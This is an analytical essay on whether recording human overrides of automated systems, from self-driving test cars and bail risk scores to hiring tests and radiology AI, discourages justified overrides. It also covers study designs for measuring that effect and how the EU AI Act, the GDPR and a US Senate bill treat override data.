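A driver may have only a second or two to decide whether to take over. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by US accident investigators on a fatal crash in Arizona, gives speed and braking figures for the car involved. At 44 mph, it covered about 65 feet every second and needed about 70 feet to stop. Suppose a driver in the same car suspects that it hasn't detected a pedestrian 100 feet ahead. If she brakes at once, she stops 30 feet short. If she hesitates for one second, she hits the pedestrian at about 31 mph, and if she hesitates for two, she hits him before she touches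 the brake. A slightly higher override threshold could easily delay her by a second, because drivers usually become surer of an error by watching for longer.

Some errors leave drivers hardly any time to hesitate before intervening. Government Technology reports that the company AMCI Testing drove more than 1,000 miles with a 2024 version of Tesla's driving assistance, and its testers had to intervene more than 75 times. AMCI's director said the most critical errors were "split-second events" that even professional drivers had to concentrate to catch.

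### California's disengagement reports

From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements and how many miles each car had driven in self-driving mode. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined disengagements as cases where that mode ended because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For each one, the company had to describe the type of road and the circumstances. It also had to say whether the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement, but it didn't have to name the test driver.

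Reporters used a simple score, miles per disengagement, to rank companies. The Robot Report called Waymo and Cruise the "leaders in the clubhouse" for 2020, with about 29,900 and 28,500 miles between disengagements. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the reports weren't designed for such comparisons, and repeated this in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

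Chris Urmson, the chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, thought tracking the takeover rate could discourage test drivers from taking over. In Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020), he described an "odd incentive" in which drivers feel pressure as they decide whether to intervene, because the company or the public is watching the rate.

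In a hypothetical example, a company's test drivers cover 100,000 miles and doubt the car 100 times. Without a takeover, the car would crash in ten of these cases and cope in the other 90. If the drivers take over every time, the company scores 1,000 miles per disengagement. If they wait until they are sure the car needs help, they take over only in the ten dangerous cases, and one of those takeovers comes too late to prevent a crash. The company's score rises to 10,000 miles per disengagement despite the crash.

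Like naviHealth's length-of-stay target, the score counts every override against someone, whether or not the override was right. But here it counts against the company, so a test driver feels pressure only if her managers pass it on. Most of the takeovers that the score discourages in this example are needless, but one necessary takeover comes too late, and that matters far more than avoiding the needless ones.

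Companies could also improve their scores without any driver hesitating to take over, by testing on easier roads or counting fewer takeovers. Law professor Bryant Walker Smith said in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* that he could do "a ton of easy freeway miles" in California and his real testing elsewhere. *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* separates interventions that prevent a collision or a traffic violation from precautionary ones, where the driver only fears a problem. The wording of the rule arguably left out precautionary takeovers, because safety didn't strictly require them. But the California DMV later said in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Two companies whose drivers behaved identically could therefore have reported very different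 numbers.

Cruise reported 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles in the first half of 2019 and 25 in 502,755 miles in the second half, so the average distance between them rose from about 7,600 miles to 20,100. Cruise credited upgrades and revamped testing procedures, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. Better software could have contributed to the increase, but so could telling test drivers to take over less readily.

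### Did the count make test drivers hesitate?

There is no direct evidence that the count stopped anyone from taking over. Urmson was describing what drivers might think, and his company had reason to prefer another measure, since its cars averaged only about 329 miles between disengagements in 2020. Waymo and Cruise criticised the reports while they led the rankings, so poor scores can't explain all of the criticism. But they mostly complained that the number was uninformative, not that it discouraged takeovers. Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use.

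In Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, a campaigner defended the reports as the only way for the public to learn what companies were doing on public roads. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others seemed disingenuous, because the companies didn't adequately explain their own disengagements.

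Managers can discourage takeovers even when nobody publishes a count. California's takeover reports didn't cover driver-assistance software, but test drivers for Tesla's assistance software described pressure to delay taking over. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, which summarises another outlet's investigation, reports that when drivers took over because they were uncomfortable, supervisors would tell them they had done it too soon. Drivers felt they had to let risky situations continue in order to keep their jobs. John Bernal, a former test driver, said he had learned to "wait until the wheels touched the white line" before braking hard.

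Tesla apparently wanted to see what the software would do, not to improve a published score. A driver who intervenes early may prevent an accident, but the engineers then can't learn whether one would have happened. These are second-hand accounts from drivers, and they can't show how often anyone waited too long. They do suggest that criticism from a supervisor may matter more to a test driver than a yearly total without names.

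### What California counts now

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, with some provisions taking effect later than others, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules end the disengagement reports and require companies to report system failures, hard braking, driverless cars that get stuck in traffic, and total mileage instead, according to California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

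In its comments on the draft rules, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025) asked the DMV to make disengagement rates a required safety measure, alongside rates of collision, injury and death. The DMV instead concluded that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It wanted data on how well the system performed, not on "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". A test driver who takes over as a precaution therefore no longer makes her employer look worse.

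Companies still have to report a takeover if the test driver was responding to a system failure, which the rules define as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. If every component works but the software misjudges where a pedestrian is heading, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned and leave the takeover out. The new count could miss some of the most valuable overrides, but managers also have less reason to discourage overrides that aren't counted.

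The rule on hard braking may even encourage early takeovers. During testing, companies must report when a car in self-driving mode brakes sharply on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Braking counts as sharp if it exceeds 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 metres per second. A test driver who takes over early and brakes gently keeps such an event out of the report.

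The Teamsters union has sued the DMV over the new rules, but CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reports that the union's complaint is about driverless trucks.

Researchers could use the end of California's reports to test whether the count deterred drivers from taking over. Some companies also tested their cars in Arizona, which had no disclosure requirement when Claims Journal compared the two states in 2020. If the count made drivers hesitate, a company's precautionary takeovers per mile should have risen in California after the reports ended, relative to its rate in Arizona. The comparison would need the companies' own logs, because neither state now publishes takeover counts.

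### The 2018 crash in Tempe

The best-documented missed takeover by a test driver had a different cause. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, the limited braking that Uber allowed could not have prevented it. Uber was relying on its test drivers, whom it called operators, to step in.

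The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer away 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The operator didn't override the system sooner because she hadn't seen that anything was wrong, not because she was reluctant to intervene. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, in which people stop paying enough attention to a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

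Uber filmed its operators, and the videos could have revealed the problem. Its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a test car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber reviewed some of the videos and caught 18 operators breaking this policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But supervisors rarely watched the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed her videos. An operator could reasonably have expected not to be caught, even though the penalty was severe.

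The investigation found no sign that Uber punished takeovers. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, operators had to take control after any unsafe manoeuvre and tag the car's errors on a tablet. They could earn a bonus for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and the operator in the crash had received one for the last quarter of 2017. Supervisors might still have informally disapproved of operators who took over too often, but these documents wouldn't show that.

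Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash, and it went back to two afterwards. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. Because the system records attention, it penalises drivers for failing to watch the road but not for taking over. It should help them notice errors without making them less willing to override. The NTSB thought the changes began to address the failures in oversight, but it didn't measure whether operators took over sooner.

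The records also undermined the operator's account. She told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction at that time, and the streaming company's logs showed her account playing video throughout the trip. Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

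### Logs that show who was driving

Investigators in Tempe had video and detailed data from an experimental car. Some rules now require ordinary cars with automated driving to keep a simpler record. UN Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 and applies in countries that have adopted it, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away. The car must log every time the system is switched on or off, signals the driver to take over, or makes an emergency manoeuvre. An entry gives the date, the time to the second and the reason, such as the driver's steering or braking. A court can therefore tell whether a driver overrode the car or responded to its signal.

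The regulation also gives a fallback user more time than a test driver often has. If she doesn't respond to a signal, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop. But the extra time only helps when the system detects that it has reached its limits. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian and gives no signal, the driver has no more time than the operator in Tempe had, and she may legitimately have been looking elsewhere.

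Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a similar log since 2017. The car stores its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system signals the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. Whoever holds the data normally has to delete it after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The authorities can request it, and so can anyone who needs it to pursue a claim over an accident.

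These logs could make overriding riskier for the driver. Once she takes control, the log shows that she was driving, and she may have to explain what happens next. If she leaves the car in control and it crashes without having signalled, the log helps to show that she wasn't driving. In the threshold formula, B rises and A falls. The log also leaves out why she took over. An entry might show that she steered at 18:42:07, but not that she thought she saw a child between two parked cars. She can't write down her reason at the time, as a doctor at a screen can, although a camera may support her account.

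German law limits this effect by requiring the driver to take over without delay, even without a signal, if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer drive as intended. A log showing that she did nothing while the car drifted towards a barrier would therefore be evidence against her.

A driver using driving assistance is responsible for supervising the car the whole time. Taking over doesn't make her responsible for anything new, so a log of the takeover should deter her less than it would deter a fallback user.

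### Blame for overriding and for failing to override

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested how people divide the blame after a crash. Participants read about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

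In some stories, the main driver would have avoided the pedestrian, but the second driver overrode the main driver and caused the crash. Participants put more blame on whoever made the error, whether human or machine. A human who wrongly overrides a car can therefore expect more blame than the car.

In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both made a mistake. When a human and a machine shared control, participants blamed the machine less than the human, even though a machine that steers into a pedestrian makes at least as serious a mistake as the person who fails to stop it.

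A driver who fails to override the car's error is therefore only partly protected from blame. The car takes some of it, which lowers A, but she still gets more than the car does. The study doesn't suggest that a driver worried about blame would be safest leaving the car alone. Its participants knew exactly who had done what, as a court with a good log would, but they judged written stories and had no evidence to dispute.

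Niek Beckers and colleagues studied missed takeovers in a related experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2022. Participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash. This suggests that people may judge a missed takeover harshly even when a reasonable driver would have had little chance of taking over.

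In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami decided a case about a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla using the company's Autopilot driving assistance had gone through a junction and hit a parked car, killing a young woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla, and awarded about $243 million in damages against the company.

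The driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, but not because he thought its decision was wrong. A log that records only "accelerator override" would look the same if he had pressed the pedal deliberately to escape a truck behind him. The verdict is also a mixed signal for drivers, because a company may have to share the cost of a crash, but the jury still assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as the company.

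### What a driver knows in the last two seconds

A record can deter people from overriding only if they know about it, and most ordinary drivers probably don't have it in mind when they decide whether to brake. Unlike a reason field, a car's log doesn't prompt the driver, who may have read about it only in a manual or a privacy notice, if at all. It is unclear how many drivers could say what their car stores.

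Even a driver who knows about the log has little time to think about it, and avoiding a crash matters much more to her. Suppose either mistake would do her 1,000 units of harm through injury and guilt, and the log adds 10 units to the harm from a wrong override. Her threshold for overriding rises only from 50% to 50.2%. The log might have more influence on slower, lower-stakes decisions, such as whether to take over when the car is following a lorry rather closely.

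She might also have absorbed a rule in advance, such as "if I touch the wheel, it's my fault". That rule could affect a reaction that takes less than a second, and a widely reported trial could spread it among people who have never heard of UN Regulation 157. But people can also learn the opposite rule from trials, since the operator in Tempe got a criminal record for failing to act.

Employed test drivers differ because producing records is part of their job. Uber's operators tagged the car's errors, worked in front of a camera and met a supervisor for 10 to 15 minutes after every shift. A supervisor who questions a takeover at one of those meetings can affect how long the driver waits before taking over the next day, even if she isn't thinking about the record at the time. So the first premise probably holds for test drivers, and whether recording makes them less willing to take over depends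 on what supervisors say about the takeovers they review.

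## Whether the overrides that are lost were good ones

Even if recording makes people override less, it does harm only if some of the overrides they give up were justified. The fourth premise of the argument for deterrence is that some were, which was only an assumption in the example with 1,000 recommendations.

Fewer overrides can mean better decisions if the people overriding have no advantage over the system. An advantage could be a fact the system lacks, such as what a patient said that morning, or a good reason to think the system gives some fact too much weight. Someone with neither will often replace a good guess with a worse one. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people checked an AI system's guesses about whether someone was a teacher or a professor. They were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a guess if its explanation highlighted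 words such as "he" and "she" instead of words about the job, because they suspected bias. But those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

The share of overrides that are good varies too much, even among drug alerts, to say in general whether the lost ones were good. An average could also be misleading, because people who become more reluctant to override mostly give up borderline overrides, which may be less accurate than the rest.

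### Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured the quality of bail judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. Judges could override it for any reason. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

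These overrides are hard to assess because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime in the city. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe how he would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues got around this with the help of the court's rota, which gave judges on the same kind of shift a more or less random mix of cases. Their method has three steps:

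1. For defendants below a given risk score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people that judge released. Some judges released nearly everyone in this group. Extending the trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of how the whole group would have behaved.
2. They repeated this for a range of cut-off scores, which gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at each release rate.
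3. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient than its designers, so the two should be compared at her own release rate. If she agrees with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier, the people she releases will have the same misconduct rate as those it would release. Their rate will be higher only if she releases riskier people than the algorithm would.

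An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. For a judge who releases 830 of 1,000 defendants, about the average share, that means about 20 more people who miss court or face a new arrest. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates or only violent crimes, so the judges weren't simply concentrating on the most serious risks.

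The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the best ones exactly, so the researchers compared judges who were very likely to do worse than the algorithm with the rest. The better judges overrode about as often as the weaker ones and used the information the algorithm had in much the same way, but they used information it lacked differently. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. The better judges more often set conditions, such as drug or alcohol treatment, that addressed a defendant's problems.

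The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

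A record that discouraged overrides would probably have made decisions more accurate for most of these judges, but it could have wasted useful knowledge that the best ones had. A court couldn't protect the best judges by reviewing only those who overrode most, because the better judges overrode about as often as the others. It would need a record to check how each judge's decisions turned out. Judges who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half too, so past results would help show whose overrides were worth keeping.

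Bail may be an unusually poor setting for human judgement. These judges generally decided from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. A nurse who has spent all day with a patient is more likely to have information the software lacks. Even for the courts, *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) found only limited evidence on when judges' overrides improve or worsen decisions.

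### Hiring managers who ignored a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant over another with a better rating.

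Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation above the average went with stays that were 6 to 7% shorter, even in comparisons between managers at the same location. This mattered to the companies because the median worker stayed for just over three months and spent the first weeks in paid training. The researchers found no sign that the managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster, though they had figures on output per hour for only about a quarter of the hires.

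Hoffman and colleagues also compared people hired as exceptions with applicants whom the same managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them and about 4% longer than the yellow ones, though the 4% difference could be due to chance.

The data didn't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. The results held up in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened. Managers who made many exceptions may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

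Cutting exceptions would probably have helped these companies, where the frequent overriders did worse. But frequent overriders didn't do worse in the bail study, so an employer can't assume that the people who override least have the best judgement.

### Errors that people miss, and errors they catch

Both studies suggest that people override too much, but they can also fail to override when the system is most wrong. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. The 184 participants who could adjust recommendations each saw 20 short pupil profiles, with predictions recommended by either a statistical model or another person.

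Participants changed only 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they made a change, it averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones. Their final predictions were slightly less accurate than those of a separate group that had to submit the recommendations unchanged.

So people can override often and still do little to prevent the worst errors. The participants did this with no override record to deter them, so a low rate of correction isn't enough to show deterrence. But many of the large errors may have been impossible to spot. If a pupil with an ordinary profile did brilliantly, nothing on the screen would have revealed it, so leaving that recommendation alone was reasonable given what the participants knew.

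Participants had the same information as the model, so they probably had few justified overrides to lose. The fourth premise is more plausible when people know or can see something the system has missed, as the hotline workers in Allegheny County did. Radiologists can also read some images better than the software. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on X-rays of children with brittle bones. In 86 instances, at least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the software, and they were right in 76. One radiologist's doubts would be less reliable than the agreement of five, but many fractures could still go unnoticed if recording overrides kept radiologists from acting on their doubts.

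### Radiologists who expected the AI's result to stay on file

A small experiment arguably comes closer than Almog's study of freelancers to testing whether a record alone prevents justified overrides. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The researchers chose the AI's results themselves and made 12 of them wrong, but the radiologists thought they were testing different AI programs. In one session the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another that the results would be deleted, so nobody could later see that a radiologist had gone against the AI.

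When the AI raised a false alarm, the radiologists wrongly asked for a follow-up scan 86.0% of the time if the AI's results would stay on file and 80.5% of the time if they wouldn't. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists also missed it in 33.0% of readings if the results would stay on file and 26.7% if they wouldn't. The radiologists should have overridden the AI in all these cases. They did so less often when its results would be kept, as the fourth premise predicts, but only the difference for false alarms was statistically significant.

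The difference is also very small. With five radiologists and eight false alarms, 5.5 percentage points is about two readings out of 40. The radiologists co-authored the study, although their colleagues hid its purpose from them, and they faced no real consequences for disagreeing with the AI. Bernstein and colleagues excluded a sixth radiologist who had doubted the cover story. That radiologist also hadn't noticed the difference between keeping and deleting the results, which shows one way a record can fail to deter someone.

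### How to find out what a record prevents

Researchers who plant errors in a system's recommendations know which ones are wrong, so they can count justified and missed overrides directly. If they also include correct recommendations, they can count mistaken overrides. A competent person must be able to spot the planted errors. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered 34 of the scores an AI system had given to teaching videos, but discarded eight because the experts' own ratings didn't settle the right answer or because finding the error took outside knowledge.

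The researchers also asked the experts two separate questions: how far they agreed with each AI score, and whether they wanted to change their own. A study of the effect of recording overrides could use both questions to distinguish nurses who don't notice an error from those who notice it but let it stand. The nurses would have to trust that their managers couldn't see how far they said they agreed with the AI.

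In real work, a planted error can hurt someone unless the researchers catch it in time. Many airports test their security staff by inserting images of imaginary weapons into X-rays of real bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) note in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that these images sometimes look unrealistic, and someone who recognises a test may behave differently. Planted errors can also change how people work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a rare letter on a screen. The students found the letter more often when the researchers added extra trials that contained it, apparently because it then seemed less rare. Staff who meet many planted errors may likewise become more suspicious of the system, and recording their overrides may affect them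 differently.

Some studies avoid planting errors. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, thought it would be unethical to deliberately show admissions officers worse scores for real college applicants, so they built two models of similar accuracy and chose at random which model's score the officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Researchers can therefore randomise what experts see in high-stakes work. But college admissions have no single right answer, so this method can't identify which overrides were justified.

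An employer could learn more about ordinary work by starting to record overrides in different teams at different times. Hoffman and colleagues used this method to measure the value of the hiring test, which the companies adopted at one location after another. After allowing for lasting differences between locations and for general trends, they estimated that testing lengthened workers' stays by about 25%. The effect seemed to grow over time, so a study lasting only a few months might miss much of the effect of recording overrides.

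Introducing the record to some teams before others measures its effect in practice, including the effect of rumours about a colleague who got into trouble over an override. The results will mislead if managers start with the teams that worry them most or tighten other rules at the same time. The employer also needs data on overrides from before the record began, perhaps from a confidential research log. Even then, the comparison can't show whether the overrides that disappeared were good ones, only how many there were.

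Researchers could isolate the fear of being judged by logging everyone's overrides and randomly choosing whose manager can see them. Both groups should get the same recommendations, because a recommendation can change decisions by itself, as Albright found in Kentucky. If both groups also fill in the same form, the effort (k) is equal, and any systematic difference between them comes from who can read the record. This design can't measure the effect of the form itself, or of knowing that some log exists. It also works only if people believe that the manager will act on what she sees, and staff in the two groups may discuss their experiences with each other.

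Expert reviewers can assess real cases that have no planted answer. They should see what the person knew at the time, but not what she decided, whether her overrides were being recorded, or how the case turned out. They also need to review cases where she accepted the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of such cases for rubber-stamping.

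Suppose staff override 500 of 10,000 recommendations, and reviewers examine 200 overrides and 200 acceptances. They find that 60% of the overrides were justified, which suggests about 300 justified overrides in total. They also find that 8 of the 200 acceptances (4%) should have been overrides, which suggests about 380 missed overrides among the 9,500 acceptances, more than the number of justified ones. Because the sample contains only eight such cases, the true number of missed overrides could be anywhere from about 190 to 730.

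Reviewers can judge only what is in the file, so they may reject a nurse's sound impression that a patient "looked wrong". Staff who expect scrutiny may also write fuller notes, which would make their overrides look better justified even if their decisions hadn't changed.

### A small study with numbers

Suppose researchers plant 200 errors in the recommendations given to each of two groups of nurses. Managers can see one group's overrides but not the other's. The group whose overrides are hidden overrides 160 of the errors (80%), and the group whose overrides are visible overrides 140 (70%). Missed overrides therefore rise from 40 to 60.

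The difference is 10 percentage points. If every decision is independent of the others, its standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.043

An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.6 to 18.4 points, which is 1.96 standard errors, or 8.4 points, on either side of the estimate. The data are therefore evidence of some loss of justified overrides, but the loss could be trivial or very serious.

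Errors are usually much rarer in ordinary work. If 20 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and people override 70% of those instead of 80%, they miss two more errors. If the visible record also reduces overrides of the 980 correct recommendations from 6% to 4%, it prevents about 20 mistaken overrides. In that case, the record does net harm only if a missed override is more than about ten times as bad as a mistaken one.

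The interval is too narrow if the same nurses made many of the decisions. Suppose each group has 20 nurses who each see ten planted errors. A nurse who tends to trust the software will probably accept several of her ten, so her later answers add less new information. One group may also, by chance, have more nurses who trust the software, and collecting more decisions from the same nurses won't correct that.

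The number ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than different people's answers, and 1 if each person catches either every error or none. With m decisions per person (10 in this study), the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

| ρ | Independent decisions that 200 are worth | Approximate 95% interval for the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.6 to 18.4 |
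| 0.05 | 138 | −0.2 to 20.2 |
| 0.1 | 105 | −1.6 to 21.6 |
| 0.3 | 54 | −6.2 to 26.2 |

Even at a ρ of 0.05, the interval includes zero, so the study could no longer rule out that the record had no effect. Recruiting more nurses helps much more than giving the same nurses more cases. At a ρ of 0.1, showing each of the 20 nurses 100 errors instead of ten would raise the equivalent number of independent decisions only from 105 to about 183. Showing 200 nurses one error each would raise it to 200, with a tenth as many decisions in total.

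The same problem arises if a hospital introduces the record one ward at a time, because nurses on a ward share a manager and pick up one another's habits. Hoffman and colleagues allowed for such similarity within each location when they calculated their uncertainty. If a study has only one ward with the record and one without, planting more errors cannot separate the effect of the record from other differences between the wards.

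## Override records in the oversight of AI

Lawmakers are already writing rules for people who oversee AI, although nobody has yet run the studies needed to show which overrides recording prevents. Overseers must be free to override the system, and their organisation must be able to show that the oversight was real. The obvious way to show this is to record what each overseer does, but a manager could use the same record to punish overseers for their decisions.

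### What the EU's AI Act requires organisations to record

The EU's AI Act has rules for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems perform in use. The logs generally don't have to show whether a person accepted the output, who that person was, or why they disagreed.

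The exception is remote biometric identification, such as using software to pick a face out of a crowd. Normally, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The log must identify the people who checked, so anyone who confirms a false match is on record. By contrast, drug-alert software usually asks doctors for an explanation only when they override an alert.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The article doesn't require anyone to record how often overseers override or stop the system.

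Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use a high-risk system. They must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

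An organisation can easily end up with a file of named overrides, even though none of this requires one. Suppose that at 10:14 a bank's software recommends rejecting a loan, and the system log stores the recommendation. The bank's case file shows that a named loan officer approved the loan at 10:31. Anyone who can match the two files has a record of that officer's override, although the bank never set out to make one.

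These articles don't prohibit a manager from using that record against her. She could argue that an employer who punishes reasonable overrides has not given her the authority and support that Article 26 requires, but that is an inference from the wording. The Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but overriding a system isn't reporting a breach. If the employer used AI to evaluate her performance from the record, that system would generally count as high-risk too.

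The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 delays them until 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Organisations therefore have time to decide what their logs will contain and who will read them.

### What data-protection law adds

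Data-protection law already gives European organisations a reason to document oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect a person. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities explained that token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant data.

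If a rejected borrower complains that nobody considered his case, the bank will want evidence that someone did. A record of overrides helps because it shows that staff sometimes changed the software's decision. But a bank that worries about seeming to follow the software automatically may then want more overrides, and a manager could set a quota. The extra overrides might be no better than random, as they were in Almog's experiment. Notes on what the loan officer checked would be better evidence than her override rate, whether or not she agreed with the software.

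The GDPR also protects the loan officer, because a log with her name on it is personal data about her. The bank needs a legal basis for using the log, has to tell her what it is for and can't keep it longer than necessary. If the bank collected the log to improve its software, it can't freely reuse the log to decide her bonus. But it could announce both purposes from the start, and it might be able to justify them. In Germany, an elected works council has a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

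An organisation could comply with the AI Act's logging rules and still leave its staff afraid to override the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor recognises this risk in its 2025 guidance.

### The Right to Override Act

The *Right to Override Act* (2025), a US Senate bill also known as S. 2997, would address that fear in health care. Senator Ed Markey introduced it on 9 October 2025, with Senator Richard Blumenthal as a co-sponsor. Markey told a hearing that nurses sometimes needed permission to override software from "a supervisor who is three floors away", MeriTalk reports. He also said that employers had punished health workers whose judgement differed from an algorithm's.

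The bill defines an override as a decision contrary to the output of AI clinical decision support. It defines override data much more broadly, as any data "related to adherence to or deviation from" those outputs. Override data therefore includes a log of acceptances, audit data and a whole team's adherence rate.

Employers would have to adopt a policy that prohibits sharing override data about a specific professional, or about a group if someone could reasonably infer who its members were. The policy would probably allow a monthly total for a hospital with 800 nurses, but not a total for the night shift on a ward with two nurses.

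MeriTalk describes this as keeping clinicians anonymous, but the bill doesn't stop a hospital from collecting or keeping their names. It also doesn't define "sharing", so it is unclear whether a hospital has shared anything if a nurse's manager opens the log herself. The hospital could still review how well the AI performs.

The ban on sharing has two exceptions. A hospital could tell patients about a decision in their own care. It could also share the data in a civil, criminal or administrative case involving malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law. The bill would therefore not have kept RaDonda Vaught's override out of her criminal trial, and it would do little to reassure a doctor who fears that the log could be used in a lawsuit.

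The bill offers stronger protection against employers. It would bar them from taking an "adverse employment action" against someone for an override that the bill allows. The term includes dismissal, discipline, a worse schedule, a missed promotion and a poor performance review. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 for a violation and up to $769,870 for a repeated one.

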